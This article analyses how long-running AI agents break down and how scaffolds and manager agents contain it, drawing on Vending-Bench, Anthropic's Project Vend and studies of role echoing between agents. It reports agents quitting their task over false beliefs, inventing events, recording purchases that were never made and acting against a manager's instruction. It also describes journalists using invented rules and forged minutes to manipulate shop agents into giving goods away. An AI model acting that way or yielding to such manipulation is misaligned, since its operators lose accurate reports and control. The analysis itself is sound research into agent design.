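# How agent scaffolds and organizational designs contain breakdowns in long-running AI agents

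## What breaks in a long-running agent, and what a scaffold can change

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop: the model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies use agents mostly to write software and answer customers, and a few have let them run small shops. Some runs last for days or months, and an agent can break down during that time. A breakdown is a lasting loss of coherent, on-task behaviour, rather than a single error such as a wrong price. The agent may repeat one useless action for hundreds of steps, escalate a complaint about something that never happened, lose the role its builders gave it, or drift into grandiose or despairing talk. A breakdown is a spiral when the agent keeps reading its own or another agent's earlier output and that output sustains or worsens the breakdown.

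Developers can address these breakdowns by training the model better or by changing its scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: its prompts, tools and memory, any other agents it interacts with, and the code that runs the loop. A builder who cannot retrain the model can still change all of these.

### The loop and the context window

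*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final message to the user or outputs a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole, longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a message with no tool call, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

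The model retains nothing of the task between calls. Its only record of the task is the text that the program sends back, which has to fit in the context window. The window is the maximum number of tokens (fragments of text about as long as a short word) that the model can read and write combined in one call. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, enough to use up the window, so the scaffold has to drop or summarise some of the text.

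The quality of a model's output declines well before its context window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The decline is gradual and affects every model to some degree. Anthropic's engineers do not expect larger windows to fix it.

Longer tasks also fail more often because each step adds another chance of error. If a model gets 99% of steps right and its errors are independent, it finishes a 100-step task without an error about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task almost never. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude-4, argues that when steps depend on one another, a small error rate per step turns reliable performance on short tasks into near-systematic failure on long ones.

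For an agent to end up threatening a supplier with ruin, its errors have to lead to more errors. Independent errors would only leave it wrong here and there. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) roughly measures how often a model's earlier mistakes, still in its context, make further mistakes more likely, an effect it calls self-conditioning. The researchers reviewed failed runs on three agent benchmarks by hand and judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). They concede that deciding which step in such a run was "correct" is subjective, so the figures are estimates.

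None of this shows whether the model or the scaffold caused a particular failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Following one failure closely helps show what a different scaffold might have done.

### A two-dollar fee and the FBI

In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by letting them run businesses, released Vending-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee for the location. It finds suppliers and orders goods by email, sets prices, and directs a sub-agent that handles physical tasks such as stocking the machine. None of the daily tasks is hard, but a full run takes more than 20 million tokens, and the tested models could read only 100,000 to 2 million at once. Andon Labs set the limit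 lower, at 30,000 tokens, so the agent could no longer see older messages. To compensate, Andon Labs gave the agent memory tools, including a scratchpad for notes.

Each model got five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model, did better on average than the one human who played, and its shortest run is the best known.

The trouble began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived as soon as the expected date in the supplier's confirmation came, although they could arrive later that day. It sent the sub-agent to stock the machine in the morning, and the sub-agent reported errors because the items were missing. A person would have waited for the fulfilment email or checked the inventory again in the afternoon. A scaffold could have made the agent wait too, with a stocking tool that returns "order in transit" or a rule that the agent must confirm a delivery before acting on it. Vending-Bench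 left the checking to the agent, which kept acting as if the goods had arrived.

The agent then announced that it would stop operating and save its remaining money, Lukas Petersson recalls in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview with him and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs. The simulation had no way to close a business. Codex would have stopped at such an announcement, since a message without a tool call ends its loop. In Vending-Bench, the same kind of message triggered an automatic reminder: "Continue on your mission by using your tools." A tool for closing the shop, or one that pauses the run and calls a person, would have ended the episode there.

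Letting the agent quit would not have saved the business, which was still fully recoverable. An agent that can quit over a false belief will sometimes do so. An exit that leads to a person who checks the agent's claim avoids most of that harm, provided someone is available.

The daily fee continued, which was good evidence that the business was still open, but the agent read it as theft. At message 311 of 1,076, it sent an "emergency" email to a list of departments about fees charged after the supposed termination of the business. At message 359, it reported a cyber financial crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. An account statement that plainly listed the business as open and the location fee as due daily might have corrected the belief at this stage, though an agent this convinced may well explain the statement away too.

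Andon Labs had programmed no reply from the FBI, and by Petersson's account the agent's messages became more existential as the silence continued. Something similar happened later on a real machine. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet whose customers wanted refunds, which staff handled by hand. When the staff did not respond for some time, the agent's reasoning filled with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse, and it produced many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. At one point it complained that 30 minutes had passed without a response. Andon Labs found that even a plain reminder about profit and feasibility, from staff or a well-meaning customer, could keep its agents on track, at least when customers were angling for bargains. It is unknown whether such a reminder would have worked on an agent already writing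 to the FBI.

The Vending-Bench agent kept receiving the reminder and being charged the fee. At message 391 it refused to go on, saying the business was "dead" and the FBI had its assets. At message 411 it replied in the format of a crime database and listed $24 as stolen, the equivalent of twelve days of fees. By message 430 it was citing the laws of physics, and at message 471 it announced complete silence. The run ended at message 1,076 with an empty reply to another reminder.

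Vibhu, a co-host of the podcast, emphasizes that the agent kept trying to quit and kept seeing the charge, about 30 times by his rough account. Each refusal was also added to the context window, so the model read it before writing the next one. A scaffold could have merged the repeated charges into one line, cleared the window, or halted the run after the third identical refusal.

Other models started from a similar point but broke down in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed him daily to threaten legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began typing out its tool calls as ordinary text and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. Andon Labs also tried removing one source of trouble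 by setting the daily fee to zero for GPT-4o mini, but sales did not rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

One run did recover. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245 and by message 970 was begging for something to do. It then started narrating itself as a character in a story, and at message 1,081 the character noticed from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after the agent tried to stock them. The agent restocked the machine and made some sales. The email had been in its inbox, but the agent checked the date only after hundreds of messages and a lucky shift into storytelling.

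### How much a full window explains

Andon Labs checked the obvious suspect. If long input alone caused the collapses, agents should fail while the window is filling up. For each of nine models the company compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the window became full:

| Model | Sales stop (day) | Window full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
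| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |

Across all nine, the correlation was 0.167, and Andon Labs concluded that a growing input could not by itself explain the failures. The correlation is weak support for that conclusion, because with only nine data points the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. Stronger evidence is that Sonnet kept selling for about fifty days after its window had stopped growing, while Haiku failed weeks before its window was full.

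Andon Labs also ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Larger windows hurt performance, even though all three were far below the model's limit. The agents used their memory tools about equally at every size. Performance still decayed over time with the 10,000-token window.

Backlund says more bluntly on the podcast that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of". He calls this almost the main takeaway from the first Vending-Bench and adds that labs were not yet training models for long contexts. Taken literally, this contradicts the 2025 finding. The conflict may be partly about wording, since the windows were full only up to a cap Andon Labs had set, and Petersson says in the same interview that their length was constant. The gradual decline that Anthropic describes could also make an agent perform worse over time without causing a failure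 on the day the window fills.

The two accounts imply different fixes. If length breaks agents, builders should keep the window short. They can use compaction, which replaces earlier history with a summary so that the same agent can continue, or a restart, which clears the window and starts a fresh agent from a written record. The scaffold would use a token count to decide when to act, and models trained on longer inputs would need less of this help. If a false belief breaks agents, they need something that checks their beliefs against the world. A token count is the wrong trigger in that case. Haiku's sales stopped on day 8, long before such a trigger would fire, and a summary written mid-crisis can carry "the business is closed" into the clean window as settled fact.

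The traces are fairly strong evidence for the false-belief account, and an offhand remark made a year later does not outweigh them. A longer run probably makes a false belief harder to correct once the agent has formed it, but Vending-Bench did not test that.

### From the simulation to a real shop

These results are out of date. Backlund says that current models survive the full simulated year "all the time", and Andon Labs has moved on to a successor benchmark that, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. Petersson (2026), in the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, describes similar progress with the company's real vending machines. The agents struggled at first and became workable about six months later, and eventually the job was too easy to be a useful test.

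The first of those real machines stood in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Anthropic reports that in phase one, a single agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the shop and lost money, with its largest losses on metal cubes that it sold for less than it had paid. On 31 March 2025, the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. By the next morning, it was promising to deliver orders in person in a blue blazer and red tie. It returned to normal after recording in its notes an invented meeting in which Anthropic security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke.

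Anthropic could not say what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered. But it thought many of the shop's ordinary mistakes came from too little scaffolding, so in phase two it added a manager agent to oversee the shopkeeper.

The builder still has to decide who else sends the agent messages, which steps it must follow before it acts, what it remembers, when the scaffold clears its context, and who can stop it. In the FBI run, the agent received messages only from a sub-agent and an automatic reminder. It could act on a delivery without confirming it, and it chose which notes to keep. The scaffold used a sliding context window and never cleared it, and neither the agent nor anyone it wrote to could stop the run.

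## A manager agent over a worker agent: phase two of Anthropic's shop experiment

The shopkeeper in Project Vend was a version of Claude that Anthropic named Claudius. In phase one, it tended to agree too easily when Anthropic's employees asked for discounts and free items. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's stress-testing team, recalls in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that one employee got $200 out of Claudius by saying Claudius had already promised a discount. Petersson told Latent Space that training had made the model a helpful assistant, and that a helpful assistant says yes when someone asks for something free.

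Andon Labs and Anthropic responded by giving Claudius a manager agent to set its goals and approve its decisions. Petersson says they prompted the manager "super hard" to put profit first.

### Three agents and a private channel

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the new design. Claudius took customer requests over the workplace chat app Slack, looked for suppliers and set prices. Anthropic put a chief executive agent named Seymour Cash above it. Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a common corporate format for targets. It could tell Claudius to sell 100 items that week, for example, or to make no sale at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic had opened for the agents, where the two also discussed strategy.

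A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise. It had no say over Claudius's decisions. It handled merchandise requests so that Claudius could concentrate on food and drink, and Anthropic thinks this clear separation of roles is part of why Clothius was the more successful addition. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports a profit margin above 40% on merchandise such as stress balls, although the shop's own branded hats sold at a 50% loss.

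In phase two, Andon Labs also split Claudius into several branches that ran in parallel, each with a context specialised for its own Slack thread. Backlund explains on the podcast that a single agent might get messages from ten threads in random order and had to jump between half-finished orders. The branches shared a little memory, so customers still felt that they were dealing with one shopkeeper. Separate contexts should also stop confusion in one thread from spreading to the others, except through the shared memory. But one branch may not know what another has promised. Anthropic also gave Claudius customer relationship software, which records customers and orders and would be the natural place to check a claim about an earlier discount.

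In the one business message from Cash that Anthropic quotes at length, Cash tells Claudius that all financial decisions need the chief executive's approval and that no price may fall below a 50% margin. On the usual definition of margin, an item that costs the shop $5 must sell for at least $10. Anthropic does not say whether any software enforced these rules. A few lines of code could have enforced the margin rule by blocking any price below twice the item's cost, which the inventory system now recorded. If the rules existed only in Cash's messages, they worked only as long as both agents followed them.

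The same message contains a subtraction error. Cash gives a third-quarter revenue target of $15,000, a current total of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap should be $12,350.80. The $63.55 error is too small to harm the shop, but Andon Labs had added Cash to watch the finances, and the goal-setting tool could have calculated the gap without a language model.

Humans were still a check on both agents. Claudius had no access to a payment interface in Anthropic's offices, so it had to go to a human before buying anything. Cash's approval therefore mattered most for what customers paid and got back.

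### What Cash approved

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and items given away fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many, so it denied roughly one in nine.

An 11% denial rate cannot by itself explain an 80% fall in discounts. If Claudius had requested as many discounts as it used to give, Cash's denials would have reduced them by only 11%. For discounts to fall by 80%, Claudius must have requested over 75% fewer than it used to give. Having to request approval may have made it propose fewer discounts. New instructions or a newer model may also have had that effect, even without Cash's review.

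The totals are also consistent with Cash having controlled discounts well, because they cover every kind of leniency and Anthropic does not break them down. If Cash denied 100 discounts and approved 25, its denials alone would have cut discounts by 80%. The other 775 or so approvals would have been for refunds, credits and other favours, which Cash would have hardly limited at all.

On both readings, the shop kept giving money away, and in a more expensive form. On an item that the shop buys for $10 and sells for $20, a 20% discount still leaves a $6 profit, while a full refund leaves a $10 loss if the customer keeps the item. Anthropic points out that refunds and credits gave up the revenue entirely. A target such as "no sale at a loss" may not prevent this, because the sale goes through at full price and the refund comes later.

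Some of those refunds were surely owed. A customer whose order never arrives should get the money back, and a shop with more machines will have more such customers. Anthropic gives the multiples without the sales volumes, so part of the increase may come from growth. The approval rate is also weak evidence, since the manager of a careful worker should approve nearly everything. To judge Cash properly, people would have to review a sample of the requests and mark the ones that deserved a refusal, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

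The way the decisions were made is better evidence. Backlund says that Cash was strict at first and kept track of the margins. Claudius would then reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. They went back and forth until they held the same view. Graham gave CBS News a similar account, in which Cash and Claudius negotiate and eventually settle on a price.

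Negotiation weakens a manager's check because the worker can keep trying until the manager approves. Cash also often got the customer's story from Claudius, which had already accepted it. A stricter scaffold would have had Claudius submit a form listing the item, its cost, the proposed price and whatever the customer had already received. Cash would then approve or reject the request, and that decision would be final.

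Cash can catch Claudius's mistakes only where the two agents judge differently. Suppose Claudius falls for 30% of customers' tricks. If Cash independently misses 30% of those, 9% get through, but if Cash falls for all the same tricks, the full 30% get through. Anthropic's explanation for Cash's poor performance is that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which points to the second case.

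One request showed such a blind spot. A product engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Cash called the idea brilliant and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop or the customer paying the other the difference if the market price moved. The US has banned such contracts since the Onion Futures Act of 1958. Neither agent objected, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

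### All-night conversations

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In the exchange Anthropic published, Cash announces "eternal transcendence" and an "ultimate final achievement". It writes that the business has gone from nothing to $527 and an infinite pipeline across four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Even after its expansion, the shop had machines only in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius replies that this is the absolute pinnacle of achievement. It lists 27 notes that chronicle the journey among the night's results, and repeats Cash's phrases under its own headings.

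The agents spiraled because each answered the other's last message with more of the same. In both messages, the sender reports that everything is complete and doesn't ask a question or request a decision. But the channel had no way to close a conversation, so one agent's final confirmation became another message for the other to answer.

Petersson hypothesizes that a few hours of this filled the agents' context with their own words instead of anything from outside, and that they then converged on the helpful assistant behavior they had been trained for. Andon Labs later looked for such talk across all the agents' records. It converted the messages into lists of numbers, so that messages with similar content ended up close together, and had a language model label the groups. One group was labeled something like religious, existential and transhuman, though Petersson does not say how large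 it was. Backlund complained that the agents had spent the night using tokens to send each other emojis.

A milder form appeared in ordinary business. In its August 2025 safety report, Andon Labs describes a deployment in which a chief executive agent oversaw two operations agents, all apparently running on Claude 4 Sonnet. When a customer suggested selling gym membership cards, an operations agent announced in capitals that it was executing immediately. The chief executive responded with praise and predicted an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION" from about $500 a month. Messages between the agents were consistently wordier and less professional than messages to customers. A chief executive agent, whose job was to keep the others on track, also broke down when staff were slow with refunds, and its reasoning filled with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse.

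In months of operation, Andon Labs saw no operations agent try to overrule or sidestep a decision by the chief executive. This is reassuring for builders who might worry that a worker agent would simply ignore its manager, but Claudius had little reason to disobey a manager that it could talk into an exception.

Anthropic says that "more aggressive prompting" eventually solved some of Cash's problems, including the nighttime conversations with the other agent. It doesn't give the wording of the prompts or say how often the conversations happened before and after the change. Anthropic also moved the agents from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 during phase two, so the newer model may explain part of the improvement. A limit on how many messages the agents could exchange without hearing from a customer would have ended each conversation regardless of the prompt or model.

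### Too many changes at once

The shop did begin to make money. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows sharp losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October onwards. Cash seems to have been in charge well before October, because its message about the third-quarter target must have been sent by the end of September. When Andon Labs published its report at the end of August, none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, including those that had worked under a chief executive for months. The timing is weak evidence that something other than the manager made the shop profitable.

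Other things also changed in phase two, and most of them could have reduced the discounts too. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 3.7 with a newer model, and later replaced that model with another. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic also rewrote Claudius's instructions, and considers the procedures it forced Claudius to follow before quoting a price among the most effective changes. Merchandise brought in new income, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made some of the tungsten cubes profitable. Anthropic's employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals.

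Anthropic did not add the changes one at a time. It says there was no clean break between the two phases and it kept adjusting the design throughout. To measure Cash's contribution, Anthropic would have needed to run a shop with the same model, tools and instructions but no manager. It had machines in three cities and could have tried this in one of them for a month, although different customers and low sales would have made the comparison rough.

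Anthropic writes that the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, the manager, and that pressure from above "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". It still thinks a more disciplined manager might have led to higher profits. The experiment cannot rule that out, since Anthropic tried only one manager, which ran on the same model as its worker.

### Coups, real and forged

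Cash's authority was shaky from the start, because a person had taken the top job in the shop by persuading Claudius, the worker agent. Andon Labs had asked Claudius to hold a vote on the new manager's name. Petersson recalls that one employee convinced Claudius that he was speaking with Tim Cook, the head of Apple, and that every Apple employee backed his suggestion, which brought it 164,000 votes. Another participant then persuaded Claudius that the vote was to choose the chief executive, and won. Petersson says that this man resigned the next day, while Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control from him.

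The same weakness determined the outcome of a later test outside Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how Claudius ran a vending machine in the newspaper's newsroom for three weeks, starting in mid-November. The first version had no manager agent and ran on Sonnet 3.7. Joanna Stern, the reporter in charge of the machine, had to approve Claudius's purchases.

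While only a handful of people were in the Slack channel, Claudius kept to the rules and refused to order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, got it to stop charging altogether by citing an invented company rule. Claudius bought a live fish and the PlayStation, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Stern presumably approved both purchases, so human review also did little to prevent them when the reviewer was curious to see what would happen.

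After a week, Anthropic switched the newsroom to a second version with Sonnet 4.5 and a manager agent, Cash. The switch also removed some human approval, since Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without asking a person. For a while this worked. Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests.

Long came back with two forged documents: a PDF that described the business as a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring its customers fun and joy, and board minutes that suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's authority to approve anything. Claudius told Cash that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them an attempt at fraud. Cash replied that Long would have to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting on record, and that Claudius should take no orders based on the minutes until then. These answers were sensible, but the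 two agents kept discussing the matter. Cash went into what Stern calls a tailspin and eventually accepted the board's decision, which made everything free again.

The agents had recognised the forgery and chosen a reasonable test for it, but did not stick to it. Stern does not report whether any of the four people vouched for the meeting. One of them was called Rob, and if this was Barry, Cash was relying on a man who had already tricked Claudius into dropping every price to zero. Cash was also judging whether a document about its own powers was valid, and could consult only Claudius, the agent it managed. The scaffold could have included a setting that only Andon Labs staff could change, fixing who could change prices. The minutes would then have had no effect, even if both agents had believed them.

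Anthropic and Andon Labs said Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up, which made it easier to lose track of goals and guardrails. Graham added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude that Anthropic's customers use. The agents judged the minutes correctly at first and wrongly later, which is consistent with a full context window but also with the two agents persuading each other, as they had over discounts. A long conversation fills the window and gives the agents time to converge, so this one episode cannot separate the two explanations. Restarting the agents with the same forged minutes and no history would have been an easy way to find out.

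### With newer models

Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that the arrangement had improved with the latest Sonnet model. Cash now runs new projects, such as a mystery box it plans to sell, while Claudius handles the daily requests. Claudius is also less likely to quote prices that are too low, so it needs the manager's check less. By his account, Cash has become more like Clothius, a colleague with its own job, and a better model now does much of what Anthropic built the manager to do.

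This is only an impression, since Backlund gives no figures and says Andon Labs has explored different arrangements of agents "too little". The company monitors its agents by skimming their Slack messages and occasionally having models read them, and he thinks it probably misses some things.

He also describes a new kind of mishap, in which Claudius placed an order that Cash had told it to leave alone. Both agents can buy from shops such as Amazon, and Cash had said it would handle this purchase itself. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not see the message in time. Its cheerful report that it had just placed the order appeared directly below Cash's instruction. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders and that they would have to talk about its job. More authority for Cash would not have helped, because the instruction came too late.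 The agents needed something like a lock, so that once one of them had opened a checkout, the other could not start or claim the same purchase.

Andon Labs has kept the hierarchy in its newer businesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the company's shops and cafés each have a lead agent, with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics. Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, told him that the original machine at Anthropic was now doing so well that he doubted humans could do much better. This is best read as Petersson's opinion, since his company makes its money from such agents.

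Lichtenberg also describes a newer agent, Vendo, which took orders from about 25 journalists at Fortune before a conference. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior staff and said a request was officially approved. Vendo refused the request. This may reflect progress since the forged minutes, but the test was much easier because Vendo received only one letter and had no second agent to discuss it with for hours. Petersson's comment on the refusal was about illegal goods, so Vendo may have objected to the order itself without doubting the letter.

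Vendo struggled more when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. The goods arrived barely in time. A manager agent that checked the orders by reading Vendo's notes would have wrongly concluded that those items had been bought.

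## Why agents that talk to each other drift together, and what keeps them apart

The agents Seymour Cash and Claudius talked each other into discounts during the day, and at night their conversations turned to "eternal transcendence." Petersson guessed that this happened because their context had filled up with their own words. Experiments on other pairs of agents support part of that explanation.

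### How two agents drift

When two agents talk, each agent's output becomes the other's input, and outside facts make up a shrinking share of what each one reads. Suppose an agent starts with 400 words of instructions and every message is 100 words long. After four messages, the instructions are half of its context. After 60, they are about 6%, and the two agents have written the rest. A customer's complaint or a bank statement would add outside information, but neither arrives when the agents talk in a private channel at night.

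The way the scaffold passes messages shrinks the instructions' share of an agent's context, but whether this causes the drift is less certain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models departed from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. The researchers who found this hypothesize that the cause is attention decay, meaning that the model gives its instructions less weight as other text piles up.

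There is better evidence that agents fall back on habits from their training. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each response into a list of numbers, much as Andon Labs had done with its agents' messages, and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, these numbers ended up in a region characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the researchers assigned no sides and just told both copies to discuss the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than other models, while Grok 4.1 kept rebutting and agreed least.

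Where such a conversation ends therefore depends a good deal on the model, but the mechanism is still conjecture. Ko and Geiping cite one proposal that each model sends back a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies, and these small increases compound. The proposal fits the overnight conversation between Cash and Claudius.

An agent may spiral without a partner, so keeping agents apart can prevent only some spirals. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes similar talk of consciousness from a single model prompted to keep attending to its own state. The Vending-Bench agent that wrote to the FBI also spiraled mostly in response to its own output.

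### Customers that start selling

Researchers have measured one form of drift, called echoing, in detail. An echoing agent abandons its assigned role and takes on the other agent's. In *Echoing*, a study from Salesforce AI Research, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent buy hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies from another. Each agent had its own instructions and tools and a secret scoring rule to maximise, and the two could exchange only messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent, which differed in model or reasoning effort, with three versions of the seller, and ran each of the 66 configurations at least ten times, for more than 2,500 conversations in all.

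In one of them, a hotel agent offered late checkout for an extra $20, which brought the room to $160. The customer agent replied that it had saved the offer and asked the hotel agent whether there was "anything else I can assist you with". The hotel agent then booked the room at $160. Under the study's published scoring rule for hotel customers, late checkout added 3 points and each extra dollar subtracted 1, so the late checkout left the customer's side 17 points worse off.

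Echoing does not always hurt the agent that does it. A car dealer's agent asked for $35,500, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent answered as if it were the dealer and offered the car with the camera for $35,000. The dealer's agent called this a great deal and started the paperwork, so the customer saved $1,000.

Shekkizhar and colleagues report echoing in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of deal. Across all three settings, the rate was 64% to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2% to 10% for GPT-5. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply purchases. Models that reasoned before answering averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for the others, and their rate was nearly the same at low effort (32.7%) and high effort (32.9%). In the reasoning the researchers inspected, models rarely checked which role they had.

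More explicit instructions helped only modestly. The minimal prompt told the agent it was a customer agent. A longer version described what a customer wants, and the longest added that the agent represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's success. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed high under all three, and results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

The researchers suspect that the cause is training. Developers train models mainly to serve people, so a model has had far more practice as a hotel's booking assistant than as its guest. Consistent with this, customer agents lost their role more often than sellers in all three settings. The researchers also tested medical consultations, where most models echoed less, perhaps because a doctor's authority is clearer than a seller's. But Llama 3.1 8B echoed more there, at a rate of 30% against about 12% in sales.

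### What the echoing rates can support

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, which the study interprets as evidence that agents keep to their roles less well as conversations get longer. But the conversations usually ended within ten turns, so turn 7.6 was often close to when the agents confirmed the deal. Confirming a booking is what a service agent has practised, and several of the printed examples go wrong at that point. The stage of the conversation may therefore matter as much as its length. Researchers could separate the two effects by requiring agents to negotiate for 30 turns before closing a deal.

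GPT-4o decided which conversations counted as echoing, and it agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. On another sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 found it in 46%. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that their rates may be too low, but the human reviews give little support to this. People rejected 13% of the cases GPT-4o had flagged, and GPT-4o missed only 5% of the cases people found. The ranking of models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

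The study also reports that 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal despite the echoing. That figure can't show whether echoing makes conversations more likely to fail, because the researchers checked only the completed conversations for echoing. Suppose 93 of 100 conversations end in a deal and 31 of those contain echoing. If all seven failed conversations also contained it, 18% of the conversations with echoing would have failed and none of the others. The published figures would be the same if none of the seven contained it, in which case every conversation with echoing would have ended in a deal.

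The models date from 2024 and 2025, and no agent took more than about a dozen turns. The rates are good evidence that a role in a prompt can fail within minutes, but they are little help in estimating how often a current model loses its role over a month.

### Message formats that keep the roles apart

The Salesforce team got its best result by changing the message format. Each agent had to return two fields, "role", a short description of who it was, and "message", its reply. The program passed only the message to the other agent. A customer agent therefore wrote something like "customer booking a hotel room" before every reply. This may have helped because a language model chooses each word based on the text before it, and the role was now just before the reply. The study did not test this explanation.

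With this format, echoing fell to 9%. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 32.8%, because the researchers tested the format on only 24 configurations, all with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. They excluded the Gemini models, which failed when they had to combine tools with a fixed format, and one of which had the highest echoing rate. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 already had low rates without the format. The format probably helps, but by less than the difference between 32.8% and 9%.

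In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) separately tested teams of ten agents with and without a role field in every message. On a benchmark of office workflows, the field brought modest gains. Agents kept to their roles in 78.9% of turns, as assessed by a judge, compared with 72.6% without the field, and teams completed 64.7% of tasks, compared with 61.3%.

Checking the messages worked better than labelling them. In Maliha and colleagues' method, a program scores each message before the other agents can read it. The score rises if the message strays from the sender's role, does another role's job, or breaks an explicit rule, such as one against making unapproved changes. The program then has the message rewritten and scores it again. Agents kept to their role in 91.8% of turns, and task success rose to 74.6%. The researchers designed both the method and part of the measure, so an independent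 test may find a smaller benefit. The advantage over labelling still makes sense, because an agent can write "customer" in the first field and then welcome the guest in the second.

Builders should also check how the scaffold labels the conversation history. Chat software usually marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant, so if two agents read the same transcript, one will see its own messages under the other's label. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) stores each message with its speaker's name and relabels the history for each agent, so that its own messages appear under "self" and the rest under "partner". The paper reports that this eliminated echoing in conversations that people checked. This relabeling is easy enough that there is little reason to leave it out. It would probably not have solved the problem in the Salesforce agents, because each already had its own version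 of the history.

Reminding an agent of its role partway through a conversation has worked poorly. The Salesforce team appended the role to the agent's own latest message every few turns. Agents began copying the reminder into their replies, and one that had already started to talk like a hotel kept doing so. A reminder might work better if it is kept out of the agent's own messages. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested an identity reminder together with a short demonstration of the required format, about 78 tokens in all, in long coding sessions. This increased how often agents followed other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points, but a similar insert that did not mention identity helped just as much.

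### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Echoing requires two different roles, but two copies of a model with no roles and no task can also drift together. Anthropic reported this in its May 2025 system card, which describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic called the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state in which conversations tend to end up. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of the conversations went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with hardly any words. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's Kyle Fish about these tests, writes that even conversations that began adversarially ended this way.

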